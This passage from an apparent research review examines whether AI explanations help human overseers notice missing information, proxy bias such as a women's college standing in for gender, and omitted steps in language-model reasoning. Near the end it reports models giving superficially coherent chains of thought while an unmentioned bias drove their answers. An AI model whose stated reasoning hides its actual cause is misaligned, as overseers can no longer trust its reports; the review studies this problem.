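Some of the wrong answers were also fairly sensible. A participant who knows that heavier people are more likely to get diabetes has reason to think a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk, even though the bar chart doesn't show it. The instructions were to judge from the explanation, but it's hard to set aside what you already know. The study had no control group without explanations to show how many people would give the same answers from general knowledge, so we can't tell whether the explanations caused the mistakes.

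### Did the easiest explanations mislead people most?

Xuan and colleagues found that participants considered the bar chart and the map easier to understand than the other two explanations. Participants also did better on what these two showed and worse on what they left out.

The best evidence for this comes from comparing the map with the counterfactual, because both were tested with the same unanswerable statement, that BMI and glucose were the most influential of all seven factors in the patient's result. Neither explanation shows whether this is true. For the map, the researchers had picked two measurements at random from those the model used, and had told participants in a note that the others stayed constant. Even so, only about 24% answered "cannot infer" for the map, compared with 39% for the counterfactual. Participants who got it wrong usually assumed that the factors shown were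 the most important ones. A loan officer who sees loan size, income and university on her screen could easily assume that those three matter most.

The general conclusion has weaker support than this comparison. Model architecture was the hardest explanation to understand, but people did not do significantly better on its unanswerable statements than on those for the bar chart or the map. They did better only with the counterfactual, and confusion might explain why. Someone who doesn't understand an explanation may answer "cannot infer" to every statement and get the unanswerable ones right by accident. Counterfactuals do seem to confuse people. In a loan task, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found that people reported understanding them less well than explanations based on features.

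Participants who got more of the answerable statements right did about as well on the unanswerable ones as everyone else. The study therefore gives no evidence that understanding an explanation makes people worse, or noticeably better, at seeing its limits. People with more education did somewhat better on both kinds of statement. Knowledge of machine learning didn't significantly affect how well people spotted the gaps, but only seven of the 200 participants reported at least moderate knowledge, so the study provides little evidence about specialists.

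### Confidence and the feeling of having enough detail

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 72 for answerable statements and 67 for unanswerable ones. For all four explanations, people who judged answerable statements correctly were more confident than people who judged them incorrectly. This pattern reversed for unanswerable statements, although the difference was significant only for the bar chart and the model architecture.

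Xuan and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence. But low confidence might instead produce the right answers, if people choose "cannot infer" because they feel unsure. The data support this only slightly, since the least confident quarter of participants chose "cannot infer" 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.875 for the whole group. Under either interpretation, an overseer's confidence in her reading of an explanation gives her little reason to think she has understood its limits.

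Her sense of whether the explanation is detailed enough may not help her either. Model architecture was the only explanation that covered the whole model, yet participants rated it less sufficiently detailed than the bar chart and the map. Their ratings seem to have depended more on how readable an explanation was than on how complete it was. In the school experiment by Gehlbach and colleagues, readers who saw only one side's half of the arguments were similarly satisfied.

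Language models can now write readable text to go with almost any chart. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding such text to visual explanations raised people's ratings of how well they understood the AI and how much they trusted it, and the two increases were linked. If readability makes people feel that nothing is missing, as it may have in the disease study, such text could make gaps harder to notice.

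### How people filled the gaps

Logistic regressions and decision trees are much simpler than many of the models that banks and hospitals use. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, ran a similar quiz with a small neural network that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Some participants saw a chart of how much each factor had raised or lowered one applicant's score. They got 67.6% of the answerable questions right but recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. Others saw curves showing how the score would change if one factor changed, and they recognised 16.4% of the unanswerable questions. The failure to recognise unanswerable questions therefore isn't limited to medical predictions or very simple models. This experiment also had no group without an explanation.

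The researchers interviewed nine other people to find out how they reached their answers. The interviewees usually read the charts correctly, and their mistakes came from rules they had made up about how the charts worked. Four saw that a factor had lowered an applicant's score and concluded that the chart also showed whether to raise or lower that factor. One reasoned that the values of three such factors must be too low. That may well be true, but the chart shows only the effect of each factor's current value. Seven of the nine assumed that the factors named in a counterfactual were the most important ones, the same mistake as in the disease study. All nine tried to judge a factor's importance from its curve, for example by how steep it was.

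The interviews may exaggerate how readily people do this. The researchers asked which three factors had affected the score most and told people to answer using only the explanation in front of them. Most people would assume that the explanation contained an answer. An overseer working alone feels less pressure to produce one, but she also has nobody asking questions that might expose the gap. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each covers gaps in the other.

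### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth". People rate their understanding of things such as crossbows and tides highly, then lower the rating after trying to explain how they work. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of an AI model produce the same illusion.

Their model was a random forest, which combined the votes of 100 decision trees to predict the risk that a borrower would miss a loan payment. The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used tool that divides a prediction among the factors behind it. For one borrower, having three or more dependents took 7 percentage points off the average risk of 32%. These figures don't show how the factors interact, so the same number of dependents might have a different effect for another borrower. A reader who sees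 only a few cases can easily miss this.

In the online version, 107 people rated their understanding of the model on a scale from 1 to 7 at five points:

| Stage | Average rating |
|---|---|
| After studying predictions without explanations | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight questions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

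In the test, people predicted what the model would do with new borrowers. They got 2.66 of the eight questions right on average, against 1.86 for random guessing, so they had learned something, though much less than they thought.

In the online version, people changed their opinion only after seeing their results, not after taking the test or writing an explanation. In a second version, a moderator supervised 40 people, who spent longer on the explanations. Their average rating fell from 4.60 to 3.95 after they had to write down how the model worked. Asking overseers to put a model's reasoning into their own words might therefore help, but perhaps only if they make a real effort. Few overseers get the feedback that changed people's minds online, so a loan officer who wrongly thinks she understands why the model rejected an applicant may never find out.

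The explanations probably caused only a small part of the illusion. People already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any, and their ratings rose by only 0.42 afterwards. Even that increase might be due to extra time with the predictions, because everyone saw the unexplained version first. Chromik and colleagues also tested people's knowledge only after the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether actual understanding grew more or less than their ratings did.

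*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared people who saw no explanation with people who saw feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals or counterfactuals that gave a range of values. Only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and their "demonstrated trust" in it. Some common explanations may therefore add little real understanding, even if people feel they understand the model better.

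### From misreading to accepting

Neither the disease study nor the SHAP experiment tested whether people accept bad outputs. Participants in the SHAP experiment played private lenders, but their task was to work out how the model behaved, not to approve or refuse loans. In the disease study, Xuan and colleagues explained only predictions the model got right, so participants had no wrong outputs to catch.

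Noticing a gap unprompted is probably harder than the disease study suggests. Every question offered "cannot infer" as an answer, which reminded people that something might be missing, yet they failed to choose it for about 72% of the unanswerable statements. A loan officer reading an explanation has no such option, and nobody asks her which factors the explanation leaves out.

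## Loan decisions where a university stands in for gender

The lending study by Goyal and colleagues comes closest to testing whether incomplete explanations make overseers miss things. Participants reviewed a biased model's predictions about loan applicants, either with an accurate chart of the model's reasons or with no explanation. In one version, as in the loan officer's case, the chart listed the university but not its link to gender. The researchers recorded participants' decisions and whether they thought the model was unfair.

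### How the experiment worked

Goyal and colleagues used about 14,000 real loans from Prosper, a US lending website. The records don't include gender, because US lenders aren't allowed to use it, so the researchers invented a gender for each borrower, assigned so that 40% of the women and 60% of the men had repaid on time. In another version of the data, they gave each borrower a university that depended on the invented gender. Women's colleges were assigned mostly to women, while most of the mixed colleges had a fairly even balance of men and women. All were liberal arts colleges with similar rankings, so that opinions about prestige would not distort the results.

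The researchers then trained one model with access to gender and another with access to university. Both learned to penalise women, but the university model did so by penalising applicants from the women's colleges.

The analysis covers 350 people in the United States. Each saw ten applicants, one at a time, with the size and purpose of the loan, the applicant's occupation, employment status and state, and either gender or university. The screen also showed the model's prediction of whether the applicant would repay on time or late. For 206 participants, a chart showed how much each of these facts had moved the prediction toward on-time or late repayment. The other 144 saw the prediction without a chart.

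The models were logistic regressions, so the bars showed real steps in the calculation, but each model also used nine other facts about the loan that participants never saw. This omission was the same in both versions, so it can't explain a difference between them.

Participants gave their own prediction on a five-point scale from "definitely late" to "definitely complete". The researchers counted a neutral answer as agreement with the model. Nobody mentioned fairness during these ten cases. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the AI had been fair across genders and why they had disagreed with any of its predictions, with unfairness as one possible reason. Participants then read about the model's bias, judged ten more applicants and answered the same questions again.

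The survey gave people a hint by asking about gender, which someone who had seen only universities might not have thought about until then. It also asked which features might have caused gender bias. Those answers would show most directly who had spotted the proxy, but neither of the paper's two measures of perceived fairness uses them.

### Demographic parity and the 80% rule

Goyal and colleagues scored the fairness of decisions by demographic parity, which compares how often two groups get the favourable outcome:

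parity = acceptance rate for women / acceptance rate for men

Accepting an applicant here means predicting that they will repay on time. Each set of ten had five women and five men. The model accepted two of the women (40%) and three of the men (60%), so its parity was 0.40 / 0.60, or about 0.67. The researchers used a threshold of 0.8 from US hiring guidelines, which treat a lower ratio as evidence that a procedure harms a group. A participant who overturned one woman's rejection and otherwise followed the model would have accepted three women and three men, for a parity of 1. Because one decision can change parity this much, the averages are much more informative than any individual's result.

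Parity does not depend on whether the two groups repay equally often. In this data they didn't, because the researchers built in the difference. Agreeing with the biased model could therefore make someone's decisions more accurate and less equal.

### What the chart changed

The table compares people who had the chart with people who didn't, before anyone learned about the bias. "n.s." means not statistically significant.

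| Effect of adding the chart | Gender shown | University shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the model's fairness (five-point scale) | −0.89 | +0.11 (n.s.) |
| People giving unfairness as a reason to disagree | +33 percentage points | −3 points (n.s.) |
| Women accepted | −13 points | −7 points |
| Men accepted | −4 points (n.s.) | 0 points (n.s.) |
| Parity | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Accuracy | +4 points | +2 points |

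The chart made people much more likely to notice unfairness when it had a bar for gender, but made no clear difference when it had a bar for university. The uncertainty range for the +0.11 estimate is about −0.06 to 0.28, so if the university chart lowered people's opinion of the model's fairness at all, it did so only slightly.

It's harder to say whether the university chart made people less likely to notice. Both estimates suggest a slight decrease, but neither is distinguishable from zero. The standard error implies that only about one person in 20 in the university version gave unfairness as a reason. If almost nobody notices a proxy without an explanation, an experiment of this size can't detect whether an explanation makes them even less likely to notice it.

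The effect on decisions is clearer. Participants who saw the university chart accepted fewer women and just as many men, which brought their decisions closer to the model's pattern. Goyal and colleagues interpret this as greater agreement with the model's bias. Acceptance rates measure agreement only indirectly, but participants' written comments support this interpretation. Participants without charts used their own opinions of the colleges. One had "never heard of Kenyon College", a mixed college that the model counted in an applicant's favour. Participants with charts tended to adopt the model's view. One wrote of someone from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college."

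This participant read the chart correctly but attributed the bar to academic quality, which had nothing to do with how the model came to penalise the college. The people who filled gaps in the disease-risk and credit-card charts made the same kind of mistake, but this participant also made a decision about an applicant.

Parity fell by about as much with the university chart as with the gender chart (p = 0.004 and p = 0.005, both below the 0.0175 threshold the researchers used because they ran many tests). So the people who noticed the bias made decisions at least as unequal as those who didn't. Many who saw the gender bar wrote that they were trying to ignore gender, but the group as a whole still accepted fewer women. Perhaps the chart's other bars made the rejections look well supported. Participants made more equal decisions than the model alone in every condition, so the charts weakened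 a correction people were already making.

All the participants reviewed a biased model, so there is no false alarm rate from a fair model for comparison. Without one, we can't tell how much of the reaction to the gender chart was real detection, because some people might call any model unfair if they see "gender" on its list of inputs.

Goyal and colleagues also report that people who generally trusted AI were less likely to notice the indirect bias, whereas trust made no significant difference to whether people noticed the direct bias. But the estimated effects of trust on the fairness rating were similar (1.54 and 1.31), and the gender version had half as many participants, so the data don't show that trust matters more when the bias is hidden.

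### Telling people about the bias

Before reviewing the second set of applicants, everyone learned that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that decision makers should follow the 80% rule. About half of those in the university version also saw a diagram of how strongly each college was associated with women or men. The others in that version read a general warning that models can discriminate through proxies, such as postcodes standing in for race, but it didn't identify the proxy in this model.

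These are the changes from the first ten applicants to the second in the university version:

| What people learned | Fairness rating | Gave unfairness as a reason | Women accepted | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias only, no chart | −0.21 (n.s.) | +4 points (n.s.) | +3 points (n.s.) | +0.04 (n.s.) |
| Bias and college link, no chart | −0.42 | +16 points | +8 points (n.s.) | +0.06 (n.s.) |
| Bias only, with chart | −0.43 | +3 points (n.s.) | +7 points | +0.10 |
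| Bias and college link, with chart | −0.66 | +22 points | +10 points | +0.16 |

Learning which colleges were women's colleges made people more likely to recognise the unfairness, whether or not they had a chart. But their decisions became significantly more equal only when they had one. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people without a chart couldn't see how the model had used the college in a particular case, so they didn't know which predictions to overturn.

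That is plausible, but the researchers didn't test whether disclosure worked better with a chart than without one. Judging by the standard errors, the difference between +0.16 and +0.06 could easily be chance. People with charts also had more room to improve, because the charts had already shifted their decisions towards the model's bias. The full disclosure seems mainly to have undone that effect, since afterwards their parity was only 0.03 higher than that of people who had seen neither a chart nor a disclosure, which is not a significant difference.

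No group judged a second set of applicants without learning about the bias, so some of the improvement may also have come from practice or from the survey question about gender. The disclosure also told people that they should follow the 80% rule, which comes close to instructing them to accept more women. In the gender version, people with charts accepted 8 points more women after the disclosure, but their opinion of the model's fairness hardly changed, so they may simply have been following the recommendation.

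The comments show that a general warning was hard to act on. One participant thought Bryn Mawr was a women's college and worried about discrimination, but wrote that they "don't quite know how to discern that from these charts". This participant had nearly found the hidden dependency and needed someone to ask about it. Even after the full disclosure, some participants struggled to remember which colleges were mixed. Others saw no reason to intervene: "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

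### Professors and teachers

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, compared the effects of explanations that look relevant to the task with those of explanations that look sexist. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each belonged to a professor or a teacher. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanation. The other two saw the words that had most influenced the model highlighted on the screen. One of these groups saw task-relevant words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other saw gendered words such as "husband" and "she".

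To keep the highlighting accurate, the researchers trained two models on separate vocabularies and chose biographies on which both gave the same answer. The gendered vocabulary also included "dance", "art" and "engineering", which correlate with gender but don't obviously refer to it. Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all followed a stereotype. The model labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

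People who saw task-relevant words rated the model's fairness 3.53 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.54 for people who saw gendered words. The researchers didn't ask the group without explanations to rate fairness, so it's unclear whether task-relevant words raised the ratings or gendered words lowered them. Perceived fairness was closely related to how often people overrode the model. Those who thought it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, and those who thought it fairest overrode 31%.

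*When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary from the University of Texas, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gendered words, but no better at choosing which ones to override. Average accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with task-relevant words highlighted and 58.0% with gendered words highlighted. These differences are not significant. Following every recommendation would have given 57% accuracy.

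A hypothetical case shows how an overseer can override more recommendations without making better decisions. Suppose she overrides three of six wrong recommendations and two of eight right ones. She ends up with nine correct decisions, three that she fixed and six that she left alone. If gendered words then make her suspicious and she instead overrides four wrong recommendations and three right ones, she fixes one more error but introduces another, so she still has nine correct decisions. In signal detection terms, she has done little more than lower her threshold for overriding.

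An overseer's decisions could still become more equal between men and women. Without explanations, participants wrongly labelled 41.3% of the women professors as teachers, compared with 21.9% of the men, a gap of about 19 points. Explanations that showed gendered words cut the gap to about 10 points, but part of the reduction seems to have come from participants mislabelling more of the men. A bank that looked only at the gap would think its overseers had become better at catching the model's mistakes.

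The group that saw task-relevant words bears more directly on incomplete explanations. When the model had wrongly labelled men as professors, this group corrected fewer of the errors than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.011), and the gaps between men and women widened. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that relevant-looking explanations reinforce stereotypes. But this group also wrongly labelled more women as professors, so some of the change may have been a general drift towards answering "professor".

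Another reason for caution in applying this result to hidden dependencies is that the model behind the task-relevant words had no access to the gendered vocabulary. Its errors followed stereotypes because the researchers had picked biographies where they did. The highlighted words did not stand in for gender as the women's colleges did. The experiment shows that respectable reasons can make people less likely to correct certain errors, whether or not the explanation conceals anything.

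### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The models in both experiments were simple even for their time, but newer models also use proxies. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports an experiment in which language models set interest rates for invented loan applicants. The researchers replaced the applicant's race with a university, either Brigham Young or Howard, which is historically Black. The university activated the same layers as an explicit mention of race did.

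*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) gives a formal test for such cases. An explanation counts as a factor of proxy discrimination if it doesn't mention the protected attribute but all the real people it applies to have the same value of that attribute. "Attended a women's college" comes very close to meeting this test. But applying the test requires knowing who attends the college, which the chart doesn't show.

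None of the later studies here repeats the comparison between gender and university, but one includes the fair model that Goyal and colleagues lacked. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, describes an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their professional experience evidently didn't enable them to tell the two apart.

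Overseers who can't tell that a model is biased may still reduce the effects of its bias. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters who reviewed AI recommendations reached a gender-parity score of 0.791, compared with at most 0.699 for the recommendations alone. Goyal and colleagues also found that people made fairer decisions than the model used in their study. People could have produced either result without noticing the bias, because disagreeing with a biased model for unrelated reasons also reduces the bias's effect.

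Disclosing an AI's bias appeared to work well in a parole experiment. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, had 48 people decide cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's overall ethnic bias. The average gap between participants' accuracy on Black and white candidates was 26.6 points when they worked alone, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with the chart.

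But participants judged 8 cases alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the chart, and gaps of this kind shrink as the number of cases grows. An unbiased person who gets 60% of cases right, as these participants did, would by chance show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. Daish and colleagues say they concluded from a simulation that the unequal numbers were not a problem. Still, their results are close to what chance would produce, so they provide little evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

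Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people playing lenders were more likely to override an AI when its explanations revealed a penalty for women or non-white borrowers. This agrees with the occupation experiment but not with the lending study, where people who saw the gender bar accepted fewer women, so revealing a direct bias can apparently push decisions either way.

Chan's participants could also choose whether to see an explanation. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but tended to avoid the explanations. In one version of the experiment, according to Harvard's D3 research institute, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip explanations than people whose pay was neutral. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, which suggests that people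 were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than extra reading.

In another of Chan's experiments, people undervalued explanations even without a moral conflict, because they failed to anticipate how an explanation could combine with something they already knew. A loan officer who knows that Bryn Mawr is a women's college has this kind of knowledge, but it won't help her unless she looks at how the model used the university.

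## Step-by-step model reasoning with a premise removed

The lending chart left out a fact about the colleges, but a language model's written explanation can also leave out a step in its argument. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers notice a missing step as readily as a contradiction or an invented detail.

Eight hundred people in the United States took part, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person judged one case, which consisted of a photograph, a short description of the situation, a chain of thought and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The cases came from *MORALISE*, a test set of real-world moral scenarios covering 13 topics. It labels each scenario acceptable or unacceptable, based on what most human judges thought. Half the participants saw a right verdict,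 meaning one that matched the label, and half saw a wrong one.

### How the researchers removed a step

GPT-4 wrote the complete chains, with instructions to describe only what the photograph and text contained, include every critical step, and avoid contradicting itself. The researchers read every chain and replaced the ones that failed.

The researchers then damaged some of the chains. A model scored how much each sentence mattered to the verdict. The researchers created omissions by deleting one important sentence and lightly rewording its neighbours so that the text still flowed. They created contradictions by reversing the important sentence's claim, and hallucinations by adding a plausible detail that was in neither the photograph nor the description.

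An invented example shows what a deletion does. Suppose a photograph shows a man with a bicycle and a cut lock on the ground, and the complete chain goes like this:

1. A man is wheeling a bicycle away from a rack.
2. A cut lock is lying beside the rack, so the bicycle probably isn't his.
3. Taking someone's property without permission is wrong.
4. The man's action is therefore morally wrong.

Without step 2, the other steps could all still be true, but the text no longer connects the man to a theft. A contradictory version might state that the man owns the bicycle and then condemn him for stealing it. A hallucinated version might add a bystander shouting at him.

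Which step is missing matters a lot. If the researchers had deleted step 3 instead, hardly anyone would have objected, because everyone knows that stealing is wrong. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention, in which case they were arguably right not to flag it. The main pattern held when the researchers excluded borderline omissions, but it is hard to decide which omissions are borderline. When the researchers checked the complete chains, they agreed with each other 96.6% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether something was missing.

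The deletions were not trivial, though. A scoring program clearly detected the missing steps when it compared each edited chain with its original, with an average shift of 2.38 standard deviations. Participants saw the photograph but not the original chain, so a reader who could see the cut lock might have supplied step 2 without realising that it was missing from the text.

### What people flagged

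After reading the case, participants answered the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" These are the results for right and wrong verdicts combined:

| Chain of thought | Flagged an error | d′ | Missed the error but relied heavily on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 15.5% | | |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 27.5% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 | 14.5% |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.4 | 13.0% |

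The d′ values, which measure how well people told damaged chains from complete ones, are calculated from the published rates. For omissions, z(0.394) is about −0.27 and z(0.155) is about −1.02, so d′ is about 0.75, half the value for contradictions. Each person judged only one case, so these figures describe the group and not any individual's ability.

This is comparison C, which sets omissions against visible errors, and the omissions were clearly harder to notice. The difference may be partly reasonable, because a contradiction breaks an argument, whereas a charitable reader can fill in a deleted step. The researchers chose important sentences in both cases, but they had no way to make the two kinds of damage equally serious.

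The results look different when right and wrong verdicts are separated. On scales from 1 to 7, people reported how much they agreed with the verdict (agreement) and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review (trust).

| Chain of thought | Right verdict: flagged | Agreement | Trust | Wrong verdict: flagged | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
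| Omission | 31% | 5.15 | 3.72 | 48% | 2.81 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 4.68 | 3.02 | 78% | 2.07 | 1.43 |

The complete chains contained no planted errors, but people flagged 27% of them when the verdict was wrong, compared with 4% when it was right. A wrong verdict added almost as many flags as a missing step did. Some of these flags were reasonable, because reasoning that reaches a wrong verdict may well contain a bad premise, even if the researchers considered every step sound.

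A wrong verdict made people more suspicious without helping them find the missing step, whether detection is corrected for guessing or measured by d′. People flagged 48% of the chains with a missing step when the verdict was wrong and 31% when it was right, but a "yes" counted as a detection even if the reader had some other fault in mind. If 27 of every 100 readers of wrong verdicts would have flagged the chain anyway, then only 21 of the other 73, or 29%, flagged it because of the missing step. The same correction gives 28% for right verdicts. By d′, readers did worse with wrong verdicts (0.56) than with right ones (1.25).

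Park and colleagues conclude that people who agree with a verdict scrutinise the reasoning less. Across the whole experiment, agreement correlated with trust (0.82), and people who flagged an error tended to report less trust (−0.45). These correlations could also arise if finding an error made people trust the system less. The flags on complete chains are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, because the participants who saw a wrong verdict were chosen at random.

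### Did the missing step make people accept more?

When the verdict was right, people who read a chain with a missing step agreed with it less than people who read a complete chain (5.15 against 5.86) and trusted the system less, but only 31% of them reported an error. Some readers probably found the argument weaker but weren't willing to call that an error. It's possible that the extra 27% who flagged something account for the whole drop in agreement, but they would have had to lower their ratings by about 2.6 points on average.

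When the verdict was wrong, average agreement was 2.81 with a missing step and 2.54 with a complete chain. With about 100 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance, and trust was nearly identical. These results are therefore little evidence that deleting a premise made people more willing to accept a wrong verdict. Most people rejected wrong verdicts whatever reasoning came with them, presumably because they could check the photograph themselves, which is easier than judging, as a loan officer must, whether an applicant will repay.

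The last column of the earlier table seems to show the opposite. It gives the share of people who answered "no" to the error question and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more out of 7. This share was 27.5% for omissions, about twice the share for the other errors. But this is not the same as overreliance, because someone who missed a deleted step and agreed with a right verdict reached the correct decision. The figure is also uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper reports 42% for omissions with right verdicts and 35% for omissions with wrong ones, which can't average to 27.5%. A looser definition in the appendix wouldn't explain the mismatch, because its figures for contradictions and hallucinations are lower than the table's. Omissions have the highest share in both versions.

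Nobody in the experiment saw a verdict without a chain of thought, so the results don't allow comparison A, the most direct test of the question.

### Confident wording

The researchers also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. GPT-4 produced three versions of each chain by inserting words such as "might" and "perhaps" (hedged), "likely" (neutral), or "definitely" and "it is evident that" (confident). The content stayed the same and the length hardly changed.

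| Tone | Right verdict: flagged | Wrong verdict: flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% |
| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% |

Confident wording cut the share of people who reported an error by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with neutral wording, but agreement and trust hardly changed. Park and colleagues report that the largest drop, 10 points, was for omissions. This may be because a reader who half notices a jump in the argument lets it pass if the next sentence begins with "clearly".

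It's less certain that confident wording made people worse at telling good reasoning from bad. The paper describes these percentages as averages over the three kinds of error, but they match the averages over all four kinds of chain, including the complete ones. With right verdicts, for example, the three tones and the four kinds of chain both average 35.3%, while the three kinds of error alone average 45.7%. So the percentages seem to mix detections with false alarms. Confident wording may only have made people less willing to report errors, just as a warning can make them more willing. A separate false alarm rate for each tone would settle this.

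The effect is also modest for an experiment of this size. If the 800 people were split evenly among the three tones, the average drop of 8.7 points has a margin of error of about 8 points either way.

Hedged wording didn't make people flag more errors than neutral wording did. Like the routine disclaimer on the car fault trees, a "perhaps" attached to every step doesn't show what is missing.

### How often models leave steps out

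The difficulty of spotting omissions matters less if models rarely skip a step in their own reasoning. To study how often they do, Park and colleagues collected explanations from six models that can read images and used another model to sort the explanations into complete chains, omissions, contradictions and hallucinations.

The November 2025 version of Park and colleagues' paper covered 1,200 chains. The three closed models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) leaned towards omissions, at 36% to 42%, while the three open models produced more contradictions and hallucinations. A later revision used newer systems, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and put omissions at 56% to 68% of the chains it profiled. Newer models have since replaced these too.

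The higher range is hard to reconcile with another result in the revision. In a check on 50 scenarios, the judging model found an error of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's chains. The 56% to 68% may be a share of the flawed chains rather than of all chains, in which case omissions would affect roughly 13% to 16% of GPT-5.2's explanations.

Even 23% may be too high, because the judging model also flagged sound chains. With the same instructions as in this sorting, it found errors in 20% of chains that people had verified as complete. A model that produced no flawed chains would therefore score about 20%. If the judge wrongly flagged GPT-5.2's sound chains at the same rate, and caught real errors at least as often as in the omission test described below (79%), then about 5% or fewer of GPT-5.2's chains were flawed.

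In the earlier version, people sorted 300 chains from four models by hand, and omissions were again the most common fault, particularly in the closed models. Omissions may well be the most frequent flaw in this kind of reasoning, but the percentages are unreliable, in part because they depend on how much each annotator thinks a moral argument should spell out.

### Asking about omissions by name

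The question mentioned factual and logical errors but not missing information. A participant who noticed that the bicycle argument skipped a step could have honestly answered "no", because every sentence was true and none conflicted with another. The 39.4% may therefore understate how many people saw a gap.

Park and colleagues didn't try another question on people, but they did try three sets of instructions on a model that checked the same kinds of chain:

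| Instructions to the model | Omissions caught | Contradictions caught | Hallucinations caught | False alarms on complete chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for a factual or logical error | 31% | 75% | 82% | 20% |
| Identify any of the three defined error types | 79% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Check in particular for a missing premise | 90% | 82% | 80% | 50% |

When asked the same question as people, the model did no better than they did. It caught 31% of omissions with a 20% false alarm rate, for a d′ of about 0.35. Adding definitions of the three error types raised detection to 79% without increasing false alarms, for a d′ of about 1.65. The model evidently could find most of the missing steps but had not treated them as errors.

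Instructions that put more emphasis on omissions were less useful than the list of error types. Detection rose to 90%, but the model also wrongly flagged half the complete chains, and d′ fell to about 1.28. If 10 of 100 chains had a missing step, the model with the list of error types would catch about 8 of them and wrongly flag 18 complete chains. The model with the omission instructions would catch 9 and wrongly flag 45, so an overseer would have to look through 27 more complete chains to find one more omission.

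The 79% may slightly overstate the method's performance. When the researchers built the damaged chains, they had a model confirm that each one contained the intended error, and they made a new edit if it didn't. This check would tend to remove omissions that a model can't recognise, which would still occur in ordinary use.

People might not improve as much as the model did if someone told them that omissions count. In the disease-risk quiz, participants usually failed to choose "cannot infer" when it was the right answer. But they were judging what a chart could tell them, not looking for gaps in an argument, which may be easier to see.

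Two studies come closer to asking people directly. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) asked people how they checked a model's reasoning. One participant complained that "some reasoning steps make abrupt jumps", so at least some readers look for gaps. Others found the chains too long and repetitive to follow, and a missing step is presumably easier to overlook in a long chain than in a four-step one. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) planted a single error in each of 42 chains of thought. Participants had to locate the error and then classify it, with "missing reasoning step" as one of five options. That wording removes the ambiguity in Park's question, but finding an error when asked to locate one is easier than judging whether there is one at all.

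In Park and colleagues' model test, the better instructions worked because whoever wrote them already suspected that steps might be missing. The researchers point out that an overseer who hasn't thought of omissions as a kind of error won't look for them or ask a model to.

### A missing premise is not a hidden cause

Without the deleted premises, the verdict didn't follow from the rest of the argument, but those premises didn't necessarily cause a model to reach it. The researchers edited the reasoning but not the verdict, so in the bicycle example, "morally wrong" would have stayed on the screen whether or not the chain mentioned the lock.

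A patient reader can find a missing premise by checking whether each step follows from the ones before it. This check would never show the loan officer that gender matters, because her chart isn't an argument with a missing premise.

The same problem can arise with a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes answered "yes" to both, with a superficially coherent argument each time. The paper presents preliminary evidence that the cause was a bias towards "yes" or "no" that the models never mentioned. One of the two arguments must contain an error, but the other could be sound at every step and still leave out this bias. An overseer who saw only the sound argument would find no gap in it, and would have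 to ask the reversed question to discover the problem.

The 39.4% detection rate is therefore probably too high for hidden causes, even if the question's wording made it too low for missing premises. Researchers can test for hidden causes more directly by planting a hint in a model's input and checking whether its chain of thought mentions the hint, but this tests the model rather than the person reading its reasoning.

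## The same recommendation with and without a written explanation

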